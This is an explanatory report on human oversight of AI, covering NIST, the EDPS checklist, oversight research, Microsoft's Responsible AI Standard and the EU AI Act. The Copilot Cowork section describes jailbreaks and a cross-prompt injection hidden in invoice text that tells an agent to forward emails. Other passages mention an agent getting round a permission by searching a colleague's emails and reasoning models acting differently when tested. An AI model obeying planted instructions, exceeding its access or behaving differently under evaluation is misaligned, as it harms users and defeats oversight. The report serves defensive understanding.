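# Keeping humans at the centre of AI deployment: responsible AI standards in practice

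## What responsible AI standards and human oversight are

A responsible AI standard is a written set of requirements that turns principles such as fairness, safety and accountability into steps that teams must take and document. Companies write such standards for their own products, legislatures write them into law, and government agencies publish them as voluntary guidance. Many include a duty of human oversight, which assigns people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. By November 2025, ISO/IEC had a draft international standard devoted to human oversight, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), for organisations of every type.

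A person with this task is called an overseer. Some overseers also use the system, such as a radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool and corrects the tool's report. Others work in a different department and look only at monthly totals.

### From a principle to a record

A bank might use an AI system to sort loan applications. The system reads the form and the applicant's bank statements, scores the chance of repayment from 0 to 100, and marks the application as approve, refuse or unclear. Most of the past customers in its training data had a monthly salary, so it often misjudges the income of self-employed people.

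The bank starts from a principle, typically one like "AI systems should treat all people fairly", from Microsoft's *Principles and approach*. Nobody can check whether a bank has followed a principle that broad, so a requirement narrows it to something a team either did or didn't do. For example, the bank must compare wrongful refusals among self-employed and salaried applicants every three months, and a person must review each refusal before the bank sends the letter.

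A control is the arrangement that puts a standard into daily practice. For example, the software at a lender holds every refusal letter until a loan officer has opened the file, no officer gets more than forty refusals in a shift, and the officer can overturn the result from the same screen. The control also produces a record of who opened each file, for how long, what they decided and why.

In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a self-assessment list for those institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It includes concrete controls such as a maximum workload per shift, a log of every override, audits of a fixed share of decisions (10% is the example given), and authority for operators to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

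Some records prove more than others, though. Suppose the bank's log shows that officers reviewed all 900 refusals in March and overturned four. On paper the bank has met its requirement. But four overturned refusals could mean that the system was nearly always right, or that the officers were clicking through. The log can't distinguish the two. The EDPS list includes a control that can: slip files with known errors into the queue, then measure how many the officers catch and how quickly. (The bank would have to pull the test files out again before a letter reached anyone.)

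### Who decides what, and when

The bank probably bought its system from a developer, the organisation that builds an AI system or places it on the market ("provider" in EU law). The bank is then the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to its own customers. A bank that builds its own software is both. The distinction matters because the developer knows what went into the training data and where the system tested badly, while only the bank knows who its applicants are and how tired its loan officers get. If the developer never mentions the system's weakness with irregular incomes, the bank may not think to look for it.

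*AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the work of responsible AI standards and human oversight into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies, assigning responsibility and training people, and it runs through the other three. Mapping means working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring includes testing the system before release and regularly afterwards. Managing means deciding what to do about the risks, up to switching the system off. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's new term for AI. The draft keeps the four functions and their 72 subcategories and gives more attention to generative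 AI and AI agents, as gHale (2026) reports in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*.

NIST does not treat the functions as a fixed sequence. A system does have a working life, however, and people can make different decisions at different points in it. For the bank they look roughly like this:

| Stage | What a person at the bank can decide | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use it | Whether to use AI for loans at all | How well officers or a simple scorecard do without it |
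| Assessing it | Whether the system is accurate and fair enough for this bank's applicants | Error rates for each group, from tests under realistic conditions |
| Releasing it | Yes, no, or small loans only | The risks that remain, and who will oversee them |
| Operating it | Whether to let one refusal stand | The applicant's file, the score and the grounds for it |
| Monitoring it | Whether a shift in the results calls for an investigation or a pause | Trends by group, appeals, overrides |
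| Handling incidents | Whether to stop the system, whom to tell, which refusals to reopen | Which applicants the fault affected |
| Changing it | Whether a new version needs new tests and new training | What the developer altered |
| Retiring it | When to switch it off and what takes its place | Which other work depends on it |

NIST has an entry for nearly every row. These include a go/no-go decision once mapping is complete, alternatives that use no AI, and who is responsible for deactivating a system that misbehaves.

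Early decisions have the widest effect, because a manager who rejects a system at the outset prevents all of its errors, while an officer in daily operation can prevent them only one file at a time. For the same reason, the EDPS warns against using oversight to compensate for a bad product. It says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

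The last two rows are easy to neglect. An update can make the officers' training obsolete, because they learned to spot the old version's mistakes. By the time the bank wants to retire the system, its officers may no longer be good at judging applications unaided. Losing a skill by relying on a machine is called deskilling, and it can make people afraid to switch the system off.

### What counts as oversight

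*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more narrowly than ordinary usage does, as the deliberate work of monitoring a system and intervening when something calls for action. The definition grew out of a week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers in 2025. An organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them, so a bank doesn't have oversight just because a loan officer happens to notice an odd score. The work is often distributed among several people or organisations. It is effective if it makes harmful outcomes rarer or less severe.

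The last part of this definition is demanding. To establish that its oversight is effective, a bank has to compare what happened to applicants with what would have happened without the overseers; an organisation chart, or even a full log, is not enough.

Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a loop in which overseers gather information, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, do so if needed, and then watch what follows. They argue that the loop should run in at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight covers aggregate results and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

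In one worked example, a company uses AI to score recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound quality makes the automatic transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and a bad transcript can lower the score. A hiring manager sees a warning about transcription errors for each applicant and can ignore the score. A technician monitors accuracy and fairness figures across all applicants. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment. Writing all this down revealed that, with two people formally in charge, each might leave a fault to the other.

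It also shows why one layer isn't enough. Say the bank's system wrongly refuses 6% of self-employed applicants and 3% of salaried ones. An officer who handles twenty files of each kind a week will see, on average, 1.2 wrongful refusals of self-employed applicants and 0.6 of salaried ones. The officer wouldn't notice that difference. An analyst with a year of results from the whole bank would, but couldn't tell that the system had misread page three of a particular applicant's statements.

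The hiring example and the EDPS differ on who should be able to stop an AI system. In the hiring example, the technician and the compliance officer can stop the scoring module, while the hiring manager can only set a score aside. The EDPS would also let the operators who review individual decisions stop the system. That could be faster, since an operator may be the first to see that something has gone badly wrong. But one loan officer sees only a small sample of decisions and may halt lending for the whole bank over a coincidence.

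Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims for human oversight, each harder than the one before. The easiest is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if a bank's software can't read a handwritten ledger, an officer reads it instead. The second is error detection, which requires the officer to notice when a confident, normal-looking refusal is wrong. The third is synergy, where people correct the system's mistakes and leave its good decisions alone well enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

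The second and third can differ widely. Suppose a system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. Officers review every decision and correct 30 of the 50 errors, but they also overturn 40 decisions that were right. The bank now has 60 wrong decisions, ten more than without the review. It will miss this increase if it counts only the errors its officers catch. Whether applicants are worse off depends on which errors they are, since a wrongful refusal and an unaffordable loan do different kinds of damage.

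### What the overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effectiveness in terms of the overseer instead of the outcome. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. They need self-control, which is the ability to choose any course of action open to them and carry it through. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for everyone else it concerns. The first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible for the result, so the paper summarises effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

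If the loan officer's "overturn" button only forwards the file to a regional manager who restores the refusal out of habit, the officer only appears to have causal power and has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Something similar happened in Poland, where from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

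Epistemic access depends on what the officer sees and knows. An officer who sees only "31 out of 100" cannot judge the score. If the bank statements are shown too, the officer can at least look for a mistake, and will know where to look if someone has explained that irregular incomes can cause errors.

As Sterz and colleagues use the term, people lack self-control when they are exhausted or when their task is so uneventful that any normal mind would wander. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to design a system that guarded against it. At the bank, lapses in attention are more of a concern by the fortieth file of a shift than at the first.

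Overseers' intentions go wrong most easily through pay and targets. If the bank rewards officers for the number of files they close, an officer who stops to telephone a self-employed applicant loses money. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices and, at least in theory, had the power to override the system. Many passed notices without proper review, which the EDPS attributes partly to performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

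Work design can also help with motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to stimulating tasks, autonomy and a role that overseers find meaningful, but acknowledges that good design won't stop someone with bad intentions.

Record-keeping can also undermine intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand to avoid explaining themselves. This is in tension with the EDPS's advice to log and analyse all overrides. The bank could reduce the tension by asking the officer for a one-line reason for every decision, so that accepting an output is no longer less work than overriding it.

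The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not from an experiment, and their definitions depend heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. One could also object that the definition is too easy to satisfy after the fact, because whenever an overseer misses something, some condition must have been lacking. This makes the list a poor test of whether oversight works. The harm-based definition is better for that, but the list is very useful for diagnosing why oversight failed.

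### Automation bias, and where to put the person

Even a willing, well-informed officer can still be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The suggestion becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase Sterz and colleagues quote from earlier research. Laziness only partly explains this. When a system has been right 300 times in a row, it makes sense to focus on other things, so the bias becomes more likely as the system improves. Experiments have measured the effect in several professions. Hiding the score until the officer has formed a view of the application could reduce the bias, but it would take more time.

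A bank also has to choose where in the process its officers intervene. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect, so the bank sends no refusal letter without an officer's consent. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The letters go out automatically, but an officer monitoring a dashboard can stop them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "human out of the loop" for systems that run without human intervention, and "human in command" for people who set a system's overall course.

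Keeping an officer "in the loop" is the strongest of these arrangements only if the officer's approval is real. An officer who reviews forty refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift has about eleven minutes for each. If applications triple and the bank hires nobody, that falls to under four minutes, even though the officer is still in the loop. Under European data protection guidelines, as Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an organisation can't escape the rules on fully automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as automated. An on-the-loop officer with clear alarms and the authority to halt all letters might well protect applicants better than an in-the-loop officer who approves one every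 few seconds.

### Questions for any deployment

An arrangement's label is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects people. Six questions are more useful, and they apply to hospitals and software companies as much as to banks.

- Who oversees the system? The answer should name roles in each layer, and say whether the same people also use the system to get their own work done.
- What can they see? A bare score, the underlying evidence, or the pattern across thousands of cases each makes different errors visible.
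- How long do they have? The useful figure is minutes per decision on a busy day, since the time that a policy allows may not exist in practice.
- What may they stop? It could be one output, a category of cases or the entire system, with or without someone else's permission.
- What does their employer reward them for? Targets for speed or agreement with the machine can cancel any instruction to be careful.
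- What does anyone measure? Counting reviews is cheap. Finding out how many planted errors the reviewers catch, or whether fewer people come to harm, takes more work, and an organisation that has done neither doesn't yet know whether its oversight works.

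## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft builds AI models, sells them inside its office software and uses much of that software itself, so it is both a developer and a deployer. It also publishes more about its internal AI rules than most companies, which makes its Responsible AI Standard a good first case for the six questions. The fullest account of the Standard is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that this report had replaced the previous year's edition on the company's website by 2 September. The report is Microsoft's account of itself, and it summarises the Standard's requirements instead of printing them in full.

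### From six principles to two chapters

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Accountability, the principle most related to oversight, is worded as "People should be accountable for AI systems", and Microsoft asks designers how oversight can keep humans in control. The company wrote the Standard in 2019 and revised it in 2022. According to *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI rules, the 2022 version required teams to assess a system's impact, confirm that it suited its purpose, document what it could and couldn't do, and provide for human oversight.

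Microsoft added requirements for generative AI to the Standard in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on systems that remember earlier conversations, operate a computer on someone's behalf, or work as AI agents, which use tools and take actions to carry out a task in several steps. The company's role had also become harder to define, since it might adapt an outside model for one product and deploy a third party's finished application elsewhere. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to rebuild the Standard, and Microsoft checked the new structure against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

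The Standard has a Developer Chapter and a Deployer Chapter. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. It distinguishes models, platform services and applications. Models are the underlying engines, such as MAI-Image-2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Platform services, such as Foundry Agent Service, let customers build their own AI systems. Applications are finished products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The Deployer Chapter, which is new to the Standard, covers applications that Microsoft gets from other companies.

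Separating the layers makes sense because people can prevent different harms at each one. The developers of MAI-Image-2 filtered explicit violence out of its training data, which no later team could have done. The team that put the model into Bing Image Creator could add checks on users' requests and on the pictures it generates, and tell users how to report a bad one.

Core requirements apply at every layer. The first, to "know" the technology, requires a team to identify which capabilities or uses need extra assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as agents, the most capable models, or chatbots that hold open-ended personal conversations. A team that builds such a chatbot must keep it from acting too much like a person and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people.

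This lets Microsoft rewrite its rules for agents without revising everything else, and the company plans to update the requirements regularly. But frequent changes make it harder for anyone outside the company to check whether a product met the Standard, because they have to know what the Standard required when the product was released.

### Which products get a closer review

An employee who wants to release a generative AI product answers a short set of factual questions about it, and an automated process uses the answers to assign the relevant requirements. People can answer the questions without expertise in AI risk. However, a careless answer could result in requirements that are too light for a risky product, and Microsoft has added quality checks to confirm that each assessment fits its product.

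Some products also need a Sensitive Use review. Any one of three triggers is enough:

- The product could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare, and the bank's loan software would presumably qualify too.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alarm might if it failed to go off.
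- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights. Cameras with computer vision in a public square, for example, could interfere with the right to assemble.

Both intended use and foreseeable misuse can trigger review, so a team can't avoid it just by writing that nobody should use its product for hiring. Microsoft also has a category of Restricted Uses, and the Deployer Chapter prohibits any deployment in that category.

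The Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Use reviews. The same office wrote the Standard and checks that internal AI projects follow it, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*. Several other groups share the work:

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Office of Responsible AI | Reviews Sensitive Uses and advises product teams on them |
| Responsible AI Council | Brings together corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business for quarterly oversight meetings, under President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott |
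| Division leaders | Put policy changes into practice in their own divisions |
| Responsible AI champions | Help colleagues in the product groups apply the Standard day to day |
| The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Follows progress and brings responsible AI into discussions of strategy and risk |

It's hard to tell from this who can block a release. Microsoft describes the Office's work mostly as guidance, and doesn't explain what happens if the Office wants to hold a product back and the vice president in charge wants to ship it. If the Office can only advise, it lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. It may well have a veto in practice, and a dispute can at least go to executives with the authority to stop a launch. But Scott is also executive vice president of AI, and the vice presidents on the Council represent the businesses whose products come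 up for review, so they all have reasons to want a release as well as reasons to worry about it.

### Copilot Cowork, from review to release

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent within Microsoft 365 Copilot. A user might type "find an hour next week for the budget meeting and draft an invitation with the latest figures attached", and Cowork would search the calendars, pick a time, find the file and draft the invitation. Microsoft says Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities.

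Oddly, none of the three triggers mentions agents. An office agent might still meet them, since an email about a dismissal or a medical leave affects someone's life whoever drafts it, but Microsoft doesn't say which trigger applied. In practice, it may treat autonomy itself as a reason for review. That would be sensible, but it would mean the published list of triggers is incomplete.

The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. They were most concerned about harmful content, inaccurate or unreliable work, and two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt to get around a system's safety rules. In a cross-prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a supplier's invoice could contain an instruction in white text to forward the last ten emails to an outside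 address.

The product team then ran its own tests of how well Cowork resisted these attacks, avoided harmful output and stuck to its task. Microsoft reports only that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" without a loss of performance. It gives no baseline and no failure rate. The rate matters because staff at a large company may have Cowork read thousands of outside documents a day, and an agent that ignores 99% of hidden instructions still follows one in a hundred. Microsoft's own researchers have also found serious flaws in common ways of scoring such attacks and in using one AI system to grade another, so a bare statement that the tests went well is weak evidence.

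Cowork's safeguards limit it to the files and functions that its user can already reach. It refuses to rate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. It warns the user about suspected hidden instructions, and it labels its output so that recipients know AI helped produce it. An approval gate also stops Cowork from sending or modifying anything until the user explicitly approves the action, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions.

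Under that exception, the user's original request can serve as approval. If a user writes "draft a reply to Maria about the contract", Cowork can write the reply but must ask before sending it. If the user writes "reply to Maria about the contract and send it", Cowork may send the email without asking again. There is a decent case for this, because people who have to confirm something they just requested will soon confirm everything without reading, including the prompts that matter.

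But a user who writes "send it" at the start gives permission without seeing the wording, the attachment or the address, all of which they could check when approving a finished draft. For those emails, the user has moved from in the loop to on the loop. If Cowork picks the wrong Maria or attaches the version with the internal comments, the email goes out before anyone checks it. The gate therefore protects users well against actions they never asked for, but much less well against requested actions that Cowork carries out badly.

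Microsoft also doesn't explain how specific the permission has to be, or what decides whether an instruction includes permission to send. "Deal with my inbox this morning" could cover forty replies or none. If Cowork's own model decides, the system under oversight helps determine when oversight applies. Elsewhere in the same report, Microsoft says Cowork requires explicit approval before it takes sensitive actions, but doesn't mention the exception. A customer who read only that passage would expect more protection than they get.

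Microsoft describes user confirmation as a last line of defence against hidden instructions, and designs its products on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Limits on access provide most of the protection, because an agent can't leak a file it can't open. This fits the EDPS's warning against using human oversight to make up for a bad product. The limits help less when the user has broad access. A finance director's agent can reach nearly everything an attacker would want, far more than a trainee's can.

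Cowork's main overseer, then, is its user, who has other work to do and is using an agent to save time. Users see proposed actions in the conversation and can take as long as they like to approve or refuse them, though someone who approves thirty actions a day probably won't study each one. Microsoft also offers customers tools to block an agent altogether. It publishes no figures on how often Cowork's users refuse a proposed action or approve a mistaken one.

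Microsoft released Cowork in late March 2026 through Frontier, a limited programme, and made it generally available in June. Microsoft says the staged release let the team collect feedback, find real-world problems and check that the safeguards worked before more people had access. This is a sound way to release an agent, since no test suite covers everything office workers will ask for. Microsoft's account would be more persuasive with an example of a problem that the team found during the limited release and fixed before June. The team also published an application card for users that explains Cowork's purpose and limits and how to use it responsibly.

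### What the review figures measure

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Sensitive Use submissions are increasing, and almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 received since 2019 came in that year. More than 30% of the year's Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems. Nearly 30% were custom systems for customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

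Microsoft doesn't say how many releases its reviewers refused, delayed or changed. Without those numbers, the totals have the same weakness as the bank's log of 900 reviewed refusals, which couldn't show whether the officers had really checked anything. Microsoft also describes the larger total inconsistently. In one place it says it "assessed" nearly 2,500 releases, and in another it says teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases "to receive guidance". The difference matters because a team can ignore guidance but not a failed assessment.

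There is some evidence that testing changes products. When a team tested MAI-Image-1, the predecessor of MAI-Image-2, it found that the model could put children in pictures when the request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. The Copilot Health team worried that users asking the product medical questions would leave out important details. For example, someone with calf pain might not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, had more than 250 clinicians help evaluate it, and in May 2026 released it only to selected adults in the United States.

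These are real improvements, but Microsoft chose the cases, and all of them ended in a release. Readers would learn more about the reviewers' power from an account of a product that failed its review than from another success. They would also learn more from a yearly count of the submissions that the Office approved, approved with conditions, or turned down. Microsoft might reasonably fear that publishing a refusal rate would discourage teams from submitting doubtful cases, or that outsiders would mistake a low rate for laxity when it reflected good early advice. But the counts would reveal no trade secrets, and the Office presumably has the records already.

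The evidence on overseers has the same gap. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees completed its business conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. It doesn't report whether trained employees catch more errors than untrained ones, or whether anyone has tested this by planting errors. There is some outside scrutiny. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) mentions that several products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, have certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A certificate shows that an organisation has suitable processes and follows them, but not how many mistakes those processes stop.

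### Incidents and a gap in the log

Reviews before release are not enough for agents, whose risks change as they encounter new data, tools and people. Microsoft now describes its approach as continuous, and argues that organisations must be able to see what their systems are doing and step in when necessary. By the end of 2025, it had written incident playbooks on 13 topics, which its teams rehearse in drills.

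The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reports of flaws, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28% of cases as "not a vulnerability", 21.3% as disclosure of information and 13% as harm derived from AI. If those shares apply to the 600 cases, roughly 80 involved AI-derived harm. Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and indicate only trends. They also can't show whether products are getting safer, because the number of reports depends on how many people are looking for flaws. It is unclear whether all 11,000 submissions concerned AI. If they also covered the company's other software, the share that became AI cases, about one in twenty, is not a measure of how strictly the Center screens reports.

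Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the Unified Audit Log, the central record of what users and administrators do across Microsoft 365. A customer's security officer who suspected a leak would naturally have checked this log first and, finding no entry, could easily have concluded that nobody had touched the file.

A second, more detailed logging system had captured the activity, and Microsoft used it to analyse more than 90 million log entries and work out which customers the problem might have affected. It found no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed attack. Microsoft repaired the audit log but doesn't say how long the gap had existed.

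The response looks competent, and the second log was worth keeping. The incident still exposes a weakness in any oversight that depends on records. An overseer can notice a strange entry but not a missing one, because an incomplete log can look the same as a log of a quiet day. Customers also had to trust Microsoft's account of the result, because only Microsoft had the fuller record. A customer could guard against future gaps by applying the EDPS's idea of planted errors to the log, periodically asking Copilot to open a marked file and checking that the entry appears.

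### Microsoft as a user of AI

Microsoft's human resources department answers employees' questions about benefits, policies and procedures. Its advisers use Copilot inside Dynamics 365 Customer Service, a program for managing enquiries. Copilot summarises each case and drafts a reply, drawing on a shared knowledge base that spans 120 countries. An adviser reviews and finalises every draft. Microsoft says that the department now handles 20% more cases and that 72% of advisers use the tool in a given month. The company restricts access to sensitive data and trained advisers on what the tool can and can't do.

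The adviser is a human in the loop with real authority, which is a better safeguard than an automatic reply, but it is unclear whether advisers catch Copilot's mistakes. If they work the same hours as before, handling 20% more cases means the average case takes a sixth less time, say 25 minutes instead of 30. Ideally advisers save that time by searching through documents less, but they could also be checking less. The department tracks adoption, satisfaction and performance, and Microsoft doesn't mention an error rate among the measures it reports.

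The design also creates a subtler problem, because Copilot writes both the summary and the draft. An employee might ask about parental leave and mention, near the end of a long message, that they are about to move to another country. If the summary leaves out the move, the draft will probably ignore it too. An adviser who compares the two will find that they agree, and would notice the omission only by reading the original message.

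The Licensing Navigator, another internal tool, answers over 1,000 questions a week about Microsoft's licence terms and links each answer to the relevant passage, such as a particular clause, so users can check it. Microsoft doesn't mention similar links in the human resources tool, though they may exist. Microsoft could also compare the errors in answers from the 28% of advisers who don't use Copilot in a given month with those in everyone else's. This would take little effort, though the comparison would be rough because advisers who avoid the tool may differ in other ways.

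The new Deployer Chapter seems designed for this kind of internal use. Its four objectives are to assess the underlying application, deploy it in a trustworthy way, detect and respond to issues, and inform users. To assess an application, a team reads the developer's documentation, checks whether the use is Sensitive or Restricted, and records the plan in an internal registry. Before deployment, the team looks for risks in how people will use the application, reduces them, and records the remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. The people who supervise the system get training, guidance and a way to override or halt it. After launch, the team monitors the application, keeps an incident plan and passes useful findings back to the developer. It must also explain the application's purpose, limits and safeguards to users.

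That covers much of what an overseer needs, but Microsoft's summary leaves out how much time overseers should have for each decision and whether their targets should reward careful work. It also uses only the word "may" for teams considering how an application could shift workflows or roles. That wording should be firmer, since Microsoft's own research on knowledge workers links generative AI use with less self-reported critical thinking.

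The human resources tool doesn't fall under the Deployer Chapter, which currently applies only to applications from other companies. Dynamics 365 is Microsoft's own, so the Developer Chapter governs it. Microsoft says that deploying another company's product differs from deploying its own, partly because it has different information about how the developer built the product. It adds that it follows consistent practices when it deploys its own applications, and gives the human resources case as an example.

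The explanation works for the first objective. A company has to investigate another company's product more thoroughly than one whose test results it already holds, and making every team go through two chapters for the same software would duplicate a lot of paperwork. The explanation works less well for the other three objectives. How busy the advisers are, what they know about leave rules in Peru and whether they feel free to reject a draft all depend on the human resources department, not on who wrote the software. The engineers behind Dynamics 365 are unlikely to know these things just because they work for the same company. If Microsoft already follows the same practices for its own products, extending the chapter to them should take little extra work and would make those practices a requirement that somebody could check.

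### A draft code for the models themselves

Most of Cowork's protections sit outside the model, such as limits on which files it can access and a requirement that someone approve an email before it is sent. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which sets boundaries for the behaviour of the company's in-house MAI models, according to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports.

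*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) explains that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent that has to finish a sales report by noon might find that it lacks permission to open one of the spreadsheets. It might be able to get the same numbers by searching a colleague's old emails, but under the draft code it should stop and report that it couldn't finish, even though the user's report would be late.

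A rule of this kind could help where a gate can't, because nobody can anticipate every workaround and put a gate in front of it. But the rule is harder to verify. An engineer can read the software that holds back an email, but can judge a trained disposition only by what the model does, and Microsoft reports finding in recent research that some reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test. A model could therefore follow the code in every evaluation and still break it in actual use. A code for MAI models also wouldn't govern the other companies' models that Microsoft's applications can run on.

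The code does not yet affect any product. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a public consultation on the 37-page draft, and in September Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the company wants the code to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft plans to revise the text first.

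## The European Union's legal duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act turns into law many of the ideas in Microsoft's Standard, which Microsoft can revise whenever it likes and no regulator enforces. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that breaches most of these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The high-risk duties don't bind anyone yet, because in July 2026, days before most of them were due to apply, the EU postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

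A hiring system illustrates what the duties will involve. Suppose a logistics company advertises 20 jobs and receives 1,200 applications. It buys a system that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the top 60 CVs and decides whom to interview.

### Why a human decision doesn't make a system low-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also qualify because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and employment, including recruitment.

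Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, the company's system can be high-risk even if it only gives advice and the recruiter decides. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could add a "recruiter confirms" button and avoid the rules meant to make that confirmation meaningful.

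The Act exempts some systems with an Annex III purpose, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that only sorts CVs by language might qualify. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the type of human involvement may help a developer show that an exemption applies. The logistics company's system wouldn't qualify, because the exemptions never cover systems that profile people. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the draft guidelines' examples of high-risk systems include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a system may be high-risk if it heavily influences which candidates advance, even if a recruiter is formally responsible.

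Using a general-purpose assistant instead wouldn't necessarily help the company. Under the draft, an assistant counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the assistant sorting CVs. If the developer has clearly excluded hiring and the company uses the assistant for it anyway, the company may take on the developer's legal duties. A manager who pastes 1,200 CVs into a chatbot could therefore make the company responsible for tests and technical documents it can't produce.

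The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate ones on what developers and deployers of high-risk systems must do.

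### What the developer must build

The central oversight duty is in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as it stands after the July 2026 amendments. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and especially those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. Under the Act, as in the EDPS's view, oversight is therefore not a substitute for a sound product.

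The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the hiring system, a built-in measure could prevent the recruiter from rejecting anyone whose CV they haven't opened. The developer could also instruct the deployer to give no recruiter more than 80 CVs a day. The built-in measure is harder to ignore, but the Act requires built-in measures only "when technically feasible" and lets developers choose either kind, so a developer could be tempted to rely mostly on instructions in a manual.

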